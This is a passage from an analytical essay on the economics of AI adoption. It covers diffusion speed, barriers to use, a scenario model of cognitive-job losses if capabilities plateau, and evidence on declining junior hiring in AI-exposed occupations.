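AI spreads quickly because people can use it on devices they already own. Esposito and Zhang find that 39 to 45 percent of adults were using generative AI at home five to six years after GPT-2. Personal computer ownership took 22 years to reach that level and household electricity took 26, because families had to buy a machine or wait for a power line.

Small firms are using AI too, which reflects the low cost of starting. In Willison's October averages, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, a slightly higher share than among firms with five to nine or ten to nineteen. Use is still highest in large firms, where expensive technologies usually begin. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds workers using AI in firms that haven't formally adopted it, so workers don't always wait for a manager's approval.

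Software vendors speed adoption further by adding AI to products that firms already have. People may not notice they are using it, which helps it spread but makes its use hard to measure. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound partly because workers may not think of automatic writing suggestions as AI. Bontadini and colleagues add that users who rent AI through the cloud can benefit from falling prices without replacing equipment. Their price index, taken alone, points to extensive adoption in the coming years.

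Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and people whose jobs make them likely users are also more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues think that learning to use AI takes effort at first, but that each later use takes little. If they are right, people would use AI for more and more tasks for years during a plateau, just because they had more practice. But long-time users may also use AI more because the keenest people started first.

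Firms have also become better at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares businesses' plans with what happened six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Firms now seem to account for the obstacles to adoption when they plan.

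### What slows it down

Liability and restricted data appear to limit AI use in particular jobs. Ratings of what AI can do predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 percent do, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's (2026) summary of the task survey. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, tasks that involve sensitive records or where errors can have serious consequences. Special education teachers, by contrast, use AI at about twice the predicted rate. Bick and colleagues suggest that people find more uses for AI when they control how they do their work.

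The predictions about medical secretaries may instead be wrong, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps AI isn't much help at a clinic's front desk. Patel would presumably agree, since he thinks employers adopt whatever works. The survey can't separate secretaries who aren't allowed to use AI from those who have no use for it. That difference matters a lot during a plateau, because a clinic can eventually sort out permissions and contracts but can't make a frozen model more useful.

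Companies take longer to reorganize around AI than to subscribe to it, just as factories took longer to reorganize around electric motors than to buy them. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. Few firms seem to have done this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of firms using AI use it only to help people with tasks. Bontadini and colleagues also find a pattern consistent with too little investment in new ways of working, despite the steep fall in prices.

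Even at Anthropic, the time people have to review AI agents' work has become a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response. A firm that can't build such tools has to limit how much work it delegates to agents, however cheap they are.

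The evidence on regulation is weaker. Heavily regulated industries aren't behind in using AI, as they should be if rules kept it out of whole industries. In May 2026, 33.9 percent of finance and insurance firms used AI, one of the highest rates, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which restates Census data. A hospital can use AI for billing even if privacy and licensing rules prevent it from using AI for prescriptions. Such rules would do less to delay a firm's first uses of AI than to limit its eventual use, and falling prices wouldn't remove that limit.

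## How much employment falls if capabilities stay fixed while use spreads

Even if AI stopped improving, at the recent pace of adoption people would be using it for half of the work it can do by about 2030 and for nine-tenths by about 2036. How many jobs would be lost depends on what happens after a task gets cheaper. Customers may buy more of the service, employers may come up with new tasks, and people who lose office jobs may find other work, quickly or slowly. Korinek and colleagues combine these possibilities in one set of equations. They apply the equations to scenarios in which AI keeps improving, but the equations also work if its abilities stay fixed.

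### From cheaper tasks to fewer office jobs

The model starts with productivity. To a first approximation,

increase in total factor productivity = 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where *m* is reach, *d* the diffusion share and *a* the gain per task. The 0.6 is the share of US national income that goes to workers. It belongs in the formula because reach is a share of pay, and pay is only 60 percent of what the economy spends on production. In the substantial scenario for 2030, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

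The efficiency gain doesn't depend on the automation share or reinstatement. Saving $6 on an insurance file makes the economy $6 more efficient whether a machine now reads the file alone or a person reads it faster. But these two quantities matter more for employment than the gain per task does.

The model divides US workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62.4 percent, and those, such as electricians and cooks, whose tasks AI doesn't affect. The labor force has a fixed size, and in the long run everyone who leaves cognitive work finds a job in the other group. The model therefore can't produce a permanent loss of jobs overall, but it estimates how many people have to leave cognitive work and how many are unemployed before they find other jobs.

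AI can push people out of jobs in two ways. The first is net displacement, which is the work AI takes over minus the new tasks created for people. The second occurs when AI speeds up workers without taking over their tasks. For example, if AI cuts the time a claims handler needs for each file by 26 percent (a log productivity gain of 0.30), handling files becomes cheaper and demand for it rises. But demand might rise by only 16 percent, because faster paperwork isn't worth much without more inspectors and repair shops. The handlers' total work then falls to 0.74 × 1.16 = 0.86 of what it was, so about 14 percent of their hours are no longer needed.

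The 16 percent figure is based on an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that when one kind of work gets 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, demand for it rises by about 5 percent. The true value is uncertain, and Korinek and colleagues cite estimates both below and above one. If it is above one, AI that helps workers would increase employment in the occupations that use it.

Unemployed cognitive workers look for jobs in both groups, but an hour of searching outside their own group counts for only 17 percent as much as an hour inside it. Korinek and colleagues inferred that figure from how often people switch groups in normal times. Among unemployed cognitive workers who find a job, 19 percent find it in the other group. The rate is 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals. Switching would presumably be harder if many people tried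 it at once, so the more disruptive scenarios reduce the 17 percent figure to 8 percent and then 4 percent.

Wages also adjust slowly. If employers need fewer cognitive workers, some lower wage would keep all of those workers employed. The actual wage moves halfway to that level each year, and in the meantime employers lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage.

### Results for three scenarios

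The results below are for the start of 2030. Output and wages are relative to an economy without AI, while cognitive employment is relative to mid-2026.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output (GDP) | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
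| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (normally 2.9%) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (normally 3.8%) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Output rises much more than productivity. In the substantial scenario, productivity is 3.1 percent higher, and most of the remaining growth comes from a capital stock that is 14 percent larger. Wages outside cognitive work rise because those workers become scarce relative to everything else in the economy.

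The split between lower pay and unemployment depends heavily on how fast wages adjust, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed value for that speed. If wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, cognitive pay would be 42 percent lower and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, pay would be 3 percent higher and 24 percent would be unemployed. The model can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

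Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expect of AI by 2030 and ran the answers through the model. The median outcome was a 4.2 percent fall in cognitive employment, close to the substantial scenario.

The modest scenario differs from a plateau because reach still grows, from 0.14 to 0.2. It also ends in 2030, long before use stops spreading, so cognitive employment could fall much further than 0.5 percent during a plateau.

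### The same equations with capabilities fixed

In the plateau scenario, reach stays constant while the diffusion share rises to 1. The gain per task stays at 0.30, as in the modest scenario, and the elasticity of substitution stays at 0.5. The first calculation uses Korinek and colleagues' own estimate of current reach, 0.14, and assumes that AI does half of the work it is used for outright and that new tasks replace half of what it takes over.

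Suppose people used to do 100 hours of work without AI. AI now does 50 of those hours outright, and its help cuts the other 50 by 14%, to 43. New tasks add 25 hours, so people are left with 68 hours of work, 32 fewer than before.

Only 14 percent of the economy's work is within AI's reach, so the total loss of work is 0.14 × 0.32 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent. The same number of workers spread out over the remaining work, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − 0.045) = 1.047 times as many workers, and the non-cognitive group grows by 4.7 percent. That group began with 37.6 percent of workers and the cognitive group with 62.4 percent, so cognitive employment falls by 4.7 × 37.6/62.4 = 2.8 percent.

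The table repeats the calculation for two larger values of reach. It uses the same pairs of automation and reinstatement values as the three scenarios, so "severe" means that AI does 90 percent of its work outright and no new tasks appear.

| Reach | Productivity gain | Fall in cognitive employment: mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.5% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 5.4% | 6% | 13% | 23% |
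| 0.5 | 9% | 11% | 26% | 51% |

About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, and roughly 100 million of them work in cognitive occupations. Each percentage point in the last three columns therefore represents about a million people who would have to work outside those occupations.

The middle row deserves the most attention because a reach of about 0.3 seemed the most reasonable estimate for the systems of late 2026. Results on complete freelance projects suggested that AI can do about a third of that work alone. At that reach, an automation share of one-third lowers employment by 5 percent if new tasks replace half of the automated work. The automation share would probably rise as firms learned to delegate. About three-quarters of Claude use through other companies' software already looks like automation, compared with half in the chat application.

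A plateau should also strengthen reinstatement, because AI wouldn't go on to take over the new tasks. In the US, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then appeared about half as fast as old ones were automated over the next three decades. If new tasks fully replaced automated ones again, a reach of 0.3 and an automation share of one-half would reduce cognitive employment by only about 1 percent. A fall of 5 to 13 percent seems most defensible, though nobody has measured how many new tasks AI creates. Patel's guess that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear is consistent with every figure in the middle row, including the severe case.

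The 51 percent figure also assumes that machines stay cheap enough relative to labor that firms don't give automated tasks back to workers. With this much automation, machines might become too expensive. If the supply of capital responded as Korinek and colleagues assume, renting it would cost about 30 percent more and wages would be about a quarter lower, which would wipe out the saving on many automated tasks. If supply responded twice as strongly, which they take as the usual long-run value, automation would stay profitable. So half of cognitive jobs could disappear only if firms could also build or buy an enormous amount of computing equipment without driving up its price.

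AI may also never be used for everything it can do. If use stopped at 70 percent of a reach of 0.3, the loss would be 4 to 14 percent instead of 6 to 23. All these losses are measured from 2024, before most firms used language models. If a fifth of reachable work is now done with AI, as workers' reported hours suggest, cognitive employment should already be heading for 1 to 3.5 percent below its 2024 level.

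### Large job losses can come with small gains

In the severe case with a reach of 0.3, 23 percent of cognitive jobs disappear and productivity rises by about 5 percent. Job losses can be this much larger than the productivity gain because displacement doesn't depend on how much the employer saves. Economists call automation that saves little "so-so automation".

The effect on wages depends on how much capital gets built. Under Korinek and colleagues' assumption about capital, the average wage would end about 5 percent above its path without AI in the mild case and about 9 percent below it in the severe case. If firms could get any amount of capital at an unchanged price, the average wage would instead rise by about 12 percent in the severe case.

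Daron Acemoglu's low estimate comes from the same kind of productivity formula. Korinek and colleagues put his estimate slightly below the 1.6 percent of GDP in their modest scenario. It dates from 2025 and concerns much weaker systems than today's, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still sound. Anyone defending a much larger estimate has to explain which of the three quantities is larger, and why.

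Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, has given a much larger estimate. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), he told a Harvard audience in September that current models, used as people now use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. Over a decade, that would make workers almost 20 percent more productive. McCrory based the estimate on how long users' tasks take. An earlier estimate of this kind, from conversations with Claude, put the gain per task at 1.6, while field trials and experience at leading firms suggest 0.30 to 0.45. The lower figures, which McCrory's own paper uses, are a safer guide to the whole economy because people choose which tasks to bring to Claude and don't all count the time they later spend checking its work.

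Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give a reason why even much better AI might add little. They divide production into intelligence, meaning anything a person could do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. Each needs the other. A smarter controller reduces waste in a car factory, but the machines still have a maximum speed. Each addition of AI therefore raises output by less than the one before. If they're right, a plateau would reduce economic growth by less than AI developers tend to think.

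In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise while AI takes over the first intelligence tasks, then fall as more people move into physical work. A few years of rising pay therefore wouldn't show that workers were safe from later wage losses. That simulation holds the amount of AI equipment fixed. When the equipment instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and then level off, so building more data centers during a plateau might help workers even if the models never improved. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in intelligence work is shrinking, which makes that share useful to monitor.

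In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend distinguishing levels from growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but still think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than the double-digit rates that AI insiders predict. Double-digit growth would require, among other things, automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the things AI automates, and AI that speeds up research explosively. A plateau in capabilities rules out the explosive speedup in research and limits how much of the economy can be automated. A productivity gain of 5.4 percent, spread over ten years, adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing after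 that.

### Unfilled vacancies or layoffs

The same fall in employment does much less damage if it happens slowly. In the model, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month in normal times, or around 7 percent a year. An employer who needs fewer people can leave the positions of workers who quit empty, and has to lay people off only when the surplus exceeds the number who quit.

The table shows how fast cognitive employment would fall in its worst month during a plateau. The three columns are for different speeds of adoption, measured by how long AI use takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of reachable work. Workers' reported hours of AI use imply thirteen years. The rise takes nine years in the substantial scenario and six in the extreme scenario.

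| | 13 years | 9 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 0.3, mild | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Reach 0.3, severe | 0.19% | 0.27% | 0.40% |
| Reach 0.5, severe | 0.51% | 0.74% | 1.08% |

With a reach of 0.3, employment falls by well under 0.63 percent a month, even in the severe case at the fastest pace. With a reach of 0.5, the fall exceeds that rate at the two faster paces. Taken at face value, these results mean that a plateau would cause mass layoffs only if AI could already do far more than the evidence suggests and firms adopted it unusually fast.

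This calculation may understate layoffs. People are less likely to quit when other jobs are hard to find, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that a little over half of quits depend on job prospects. If the chance of finding work halved, quits would fall to about 0.46 percent a month, and with a reach of 0.5 even the slowest pace would involve layoffs. The calculation also treats 100 million cognitive workers as if they had a single employer. An insurer that needed half as many claims handlers within two years would have to cut their number by almost 3 percent a month, regardless of what was happening at hospitals and law firms. However, the model leaves out retirement, which would let employers shrink further without dismissing anyone.

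Leaving vacancies unfilled also hurts people, but they are job seekers rather than current staff. A claims handler who quits an insurer that isn't hiring may find that other insurers aren't hiring either, and someone leaving college never gets the trainee position. In the model, unemployment can rise without any layoffs, because people keep leaving cognitive jobs while fewer openings appear.

The extreme scenario shows how much timing matters. Nearly all of its 21.5 percent fall comes after 2027, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers end up unemployed, even though the fall averages just under 0.6 percent a month, less than the normal rate of quits.

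### When replacement could be sudden

So far, employment has fallen smoothly because use has spread smoothly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the two capability thresholds mentioned earlier, describes a case in which employment wouldn't fall smoothly.

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder working alone produces little, because the job also needs writing. A balanced team of six specialists produces 13.8 units per person, far more than its members could produce separately. Firms can also run copies of an AI agent at a cost of 1 each, and in the cases relevant here, people won't work for less than 1 either.

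In the first case, AI agents and people work in the same firm. As the AI's skill at coding and writing rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually cuts its specialists from 4.6 (the model allows fractions of a person) to none. In the second case, people and AI work in separate, competing firms. The AI's skills stay at 4 while its ability to coordinate with other copies of itself improves. No specialists lose their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made up entirely of AI can undercut the human ones and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

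Improving AI drives both cases, but the sudden one could still happen during a plateau because it depends on relative costs, and prices can keep falling. With coordination stuck at 0.80, the paper's formulas give about 12.2 units for each AI copy, against 13.8 for each person in the best human team. AI firms would win once the cost of running a copy fell by about 11 percent, a small drop compared with recent declines in AI prices.

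The result is all-or-nothing largely because the example makes every human team identical and gives them all the same rival, so they all fail at the same moment. Real insurers differ in their costs, licenses and customers, and some would survive for years. Imas and colleagues also stress that current AI agents coordinate poorly, citing a 2025 study in which systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of benchmark tasks. Models have improved since then, but agents that fail that often would have to be extremely cheap to make up for it. Sudden replacement during a plateau seems most likely in a narrow field where software can check the results and customers care mainly about price.

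Pay can fall even when nobody loses a job. In another version of the example, AI matches the average person's skill and coordination. All fourteen people keep working, but the AI copies push down the price of what they produce, and the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90.

### If displaced workers spend less

Korinek and colleagues say their model leaves out financial crises, politics and advances in robotics, among other things. It also treats workers within each group as identical and assumes that someone who switches groups immediately earns the going wage there, with no penalty for lost experience. That surely makes the transition look easier than it would be. The model also ignores the sales that other firms lose when people who have lost their jobs spend less, and this omission could change the employment figures most.

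*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* recounts an argument the writer Martin Ford made years ago. Businesses sell largely to people who earn wages, so an economy that automated most jobs would run short of customers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms would keep automating even if they foresaw the lost sales, because each firm keeps all of its savings and bears only a small part of the loss. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and AI can do the job for $15,000. The worker spends half of any income on the industry's products and recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits. Replacing this worker saves the employer $35,000 and costs the industry $17,500 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the employer loses only $1,750 of those sales. With these proportions and many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would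 be best for their combined profits. A monopolist wouldn't automate more than is best for its profits, because it would bear all of the lost sales.

This argument holds even if AI doesn't improve. If AI gets cheaper, the gap between what a firm saves and what it loses widens, so the problem could get worse during a plateau. The size of the problem is much less certain. The basic version of the argument assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and it counts money spent elsewhere as lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear when owners spend some of their profits on those products. Money spent elsewhere, such as on data centers, is also still demand for the economy as a whole.

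Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes a spiral in which lower sales squeeze profits, firms respond by automating more, and workers' share of income falls toward zero. This collapse occurs only if AI capability grows faster than a certain threshold. In a plateau, capability doesn't grow, so by Chen's account the collapse couldn't happen, though workers' share could still settle at a lower level. It isn't clear that the threshold exists, because the published derivation implies that faster displacement makes the system more stable, while the text concludes the opposite.

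The most careful version of the demand argument is Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026). Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. If the government and the central bank do nothing, consumption falls, firms see weaker sales and invest less, and output can drop even as productivity rises. If the central bank instead cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment, the same automation can produce a boom. But at first, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise. Later, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero, which a central bank can't easily deliver. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, which would lower employers' costs and support workers' spending.

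These estimates don't imply a slump, and a plateau probably makes one less likely. If use spreads over 13 years and cognitive employment falls by 5 to 13 percent, demand weakens slightly each year, and central banks routinely handle changes of that size. A slump is more likely if adoption is fast or if the plateau begins with a collapse in AI investment. In the second case, spending on data centers would fall just as displaced workers were cutting back.

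## What labor markets show so far

The equations in the last section imply that, at the current level of AI use, employment in cognitive occupations will fall to between 1 and 3.5 percent below its 2024 level. A loss that small is hard to detect in national figures, which can change by as much in a year for unrelated reasons. Economists have mostly found no effect of AI on total employment, but several have found that people in their early twenties are struggling to get hired in occupations where AI is useful.

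### National totals

The Budget Lab at Yale studied the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If a town went from 50 clerks and 50 nurses to 45 clerks and 55 nurses, its mix would have changed by 5 percent. Large-scale automation should shift the mix away from the jobs most at risk. But *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' own account of the study for Brookings, reports that the mix was broadly stable over the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A wider Brookings review of the research adds that the mix has been changing about as fast as it did after computers became commercial in 1984 and the internet did in 1996.

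The measure of occupational mix doesn't capture changes within an occupation. If an insurer stopped taking trainees and hired experienced claims handlers from its competitors instead, the mix would not change.

Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. According to the Brookings review, they found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among workers in the more exposed occupations. The survey is too small to show much about narrow age groups. It also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted in any occupation.

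Danish evidence is stronger on cause and effect because it records which workers use AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to government records. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, and ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. But the study covers early chatbots, and because it follows people who already had jobs, it may reveal little about applicants who weren't hired.

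Even some economists in the AI industry see little effect on the labor market so far. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in July that the company doesn't see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment from January 2021 to June 2026 at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. It compares young workers in the more exposed groups with people of the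 same age in the less exposed ones.

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their peers' employment. It is at 89 percent of its 2022 level, and keeping pace would have put it at 110 percent. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Stanford and ADP now update the figures monthly on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*.

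The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Since 2022, young workers' chances of leaving or losing their jobs have fallen at least as much in these occupations as in others. Reduced hiring is the less visible of the two routes described in the last section, in which firms shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled.

How people use AI in an occupation seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude usage records to separate work that people hand over to the model from work they do with its help. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. The difference shrank steadily with age. More assistive use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40 and had no clear relationship with employment among young workers. This fits the idea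 that automation and augmentation affect employment differently, but it's still a correlation across occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and manuals, more easily than knowledge they pick up through practice. For example, a new claims handler mostly knows what the policy documents say, while one with 20 years' experience also knows which repair shops pad their estimates. The data provide only weak evidence on this, because the relationship between codified knowledge and slow entry-level job growth is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for education.

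Pay has barely responded. Young workers' base pay has followed much the same path in occupations more and less exposed to AI, though the ADP records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, displacement lowers pay if wages adjust quickly and reduces employment if they adjust slowly. So far the ADP data look more like the slow case.

Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry in government records. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings to compare firms that did and didn't adopt generative AI, and found that fewer people entered junior roles at the adopters. Comparing firms directly should be better than using exposure scores, but adopters also differ from other firms in other ways. For example, a company that expects a bad year might buy AI and freeze hiring for that reason.

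Anthropic is an extreme case. The junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent within a year, according to the company's own figures. Few employers resemble it, because it was growing fast and could presumably hire almost anyone it wanted.

Employers are more optimistic. In a Strada Institute for the Future of Work survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers, those who expected AI to add entry-level jobs in 2026 outnumbered those who expected cuts by almost 2.7 to 1, according to CHRO Association's *New data shows a more hopeful outlook for entry-level hires*. That ratio counts opinions, and it gives a large firm that cuts hundreds of positions no more weight than a small one that adds two. The Brookings review also warns against relying on what companies say about AI, since blaming it for a hiring freeze is less embarrassing than admitting they hired too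 many people.

The most serious doubt about the ADP result is whether it holds for the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a much larger government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations trailed that in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only 2 in the survey, a gap within the margin of error. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differed mainly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey.

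The 19 percent figure is therefore a reasonable guide to offices like our insurer's, but probably a poor one to the whole economy. The sample also leans toward large, surviving firms, and some of the young people those firms didn't hire may have found work at newer or smaller ones.

### Why a large effect on entrants barely shows

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published an estimate for white-collar work as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the institute's definition, but would have 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Here too, the missing workers are people firms never hired. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

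The gap of 1.5 million is measured against a projection of the pre-pandemic trend. It is 4.5 percent of the projected total, so growth about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before the pandemic would explain all of it. Many things could slow growth by that much, including an aging population. The drop of 700,000 is harder to dismiss because it is an actual decline and doesn't depend on the trend.

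This result is consistent with the stable national totals because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, so these young workers were at most 5.7 percent of all employees. Their employment fell by 11 percent, but would have risen by 10 percent if it had grown like that of their peers. That 21-point gap amounts to at most about 1.2 percent of everyone employed in 2022 (0.057 × 0.21). Over the same period, employment in the whole sample grew by 6 percent.

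Someone looking only at the total would see healthy growth. Unemployment figures could also miss most of the shortfall, because a graduate who wanted to work at an insurer but ended up in a restaurant is counted as employed.

### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in pay, education and many other ways, and the years since 2022 have been unusual for many reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations by measuring how much the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for them. The figures below compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, among firms in the data since 2018.

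| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| How often job ads offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | 8.0 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

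The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI started falling in those months, and they argue that the timing fits the rate increases better than it fits AI. Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release.

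In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may therefore understate how much expensive borrowing hurt software companies and banks.

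**Overhiring in the pandemic.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office workers, unlike waiters, could work from home. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. Overhiring doesn't easily explain the other 17, unless firms cut back far more than they had expanded.

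**Taxes on software research.** A US tax change in 2022 gave companies a reason to hire fewer programmers, but it can't explain much of the wider pattern. Companies could no longer deduct all their research spending, including software development, in the year they spent it. A company that took in $1 million and paid it all to American programmers had owed no tax on it, but under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. The gap is essentially unchanged when computer occupations are excluded, and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. It also kept growing after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

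**Offshoring and remote work.** Employers who learned to manage people remotely in 2020 might later have hired workers in cheaper countries. Yet the gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. This isn't a clean test, because the same category includes bookkeeping clerks, whose work firms have sent abroad for decades. Remote work could also hurt young people by making them harder to train. Peter John Lambert and Y. Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data and still found the link. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead.

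**Education** is the explanation that the ADP results don't rule out. Accounting for college degrees cuts the gap roughly in half. This may be because something other than AI has affected graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, says in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* that the number of young graduates is growing faster than the number of jobs that require a degree. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, it may affect graduates most, and accounting for degrees would then remove some of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

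The data can't fully separate these possibilities. Among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI have shrunk while the least exposed have grown, which suggests that education alone doesn't explain the pattern. The decline for exposed young workers is also steepest in the states that use Claude most, but those states probably have more technology companies too, so this only mildly supports AI as the cause.

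An economy-wide slowdown in both hiring and departures may matter more than any of these. It hurts people without a job most, because fewer positions open up. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* also lists tariffs, inflation, immigration crackdowns and low consumer confidence as possible causes. These factors could explain why young people in general are struggling, but they do less to explain why the struggle is so much worse in occupations exposed to AI.

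AI is probably responsible for some of the shortfall, in my view of the balance of this evidence, but nobody has shown how much.

### How economists read the evidence

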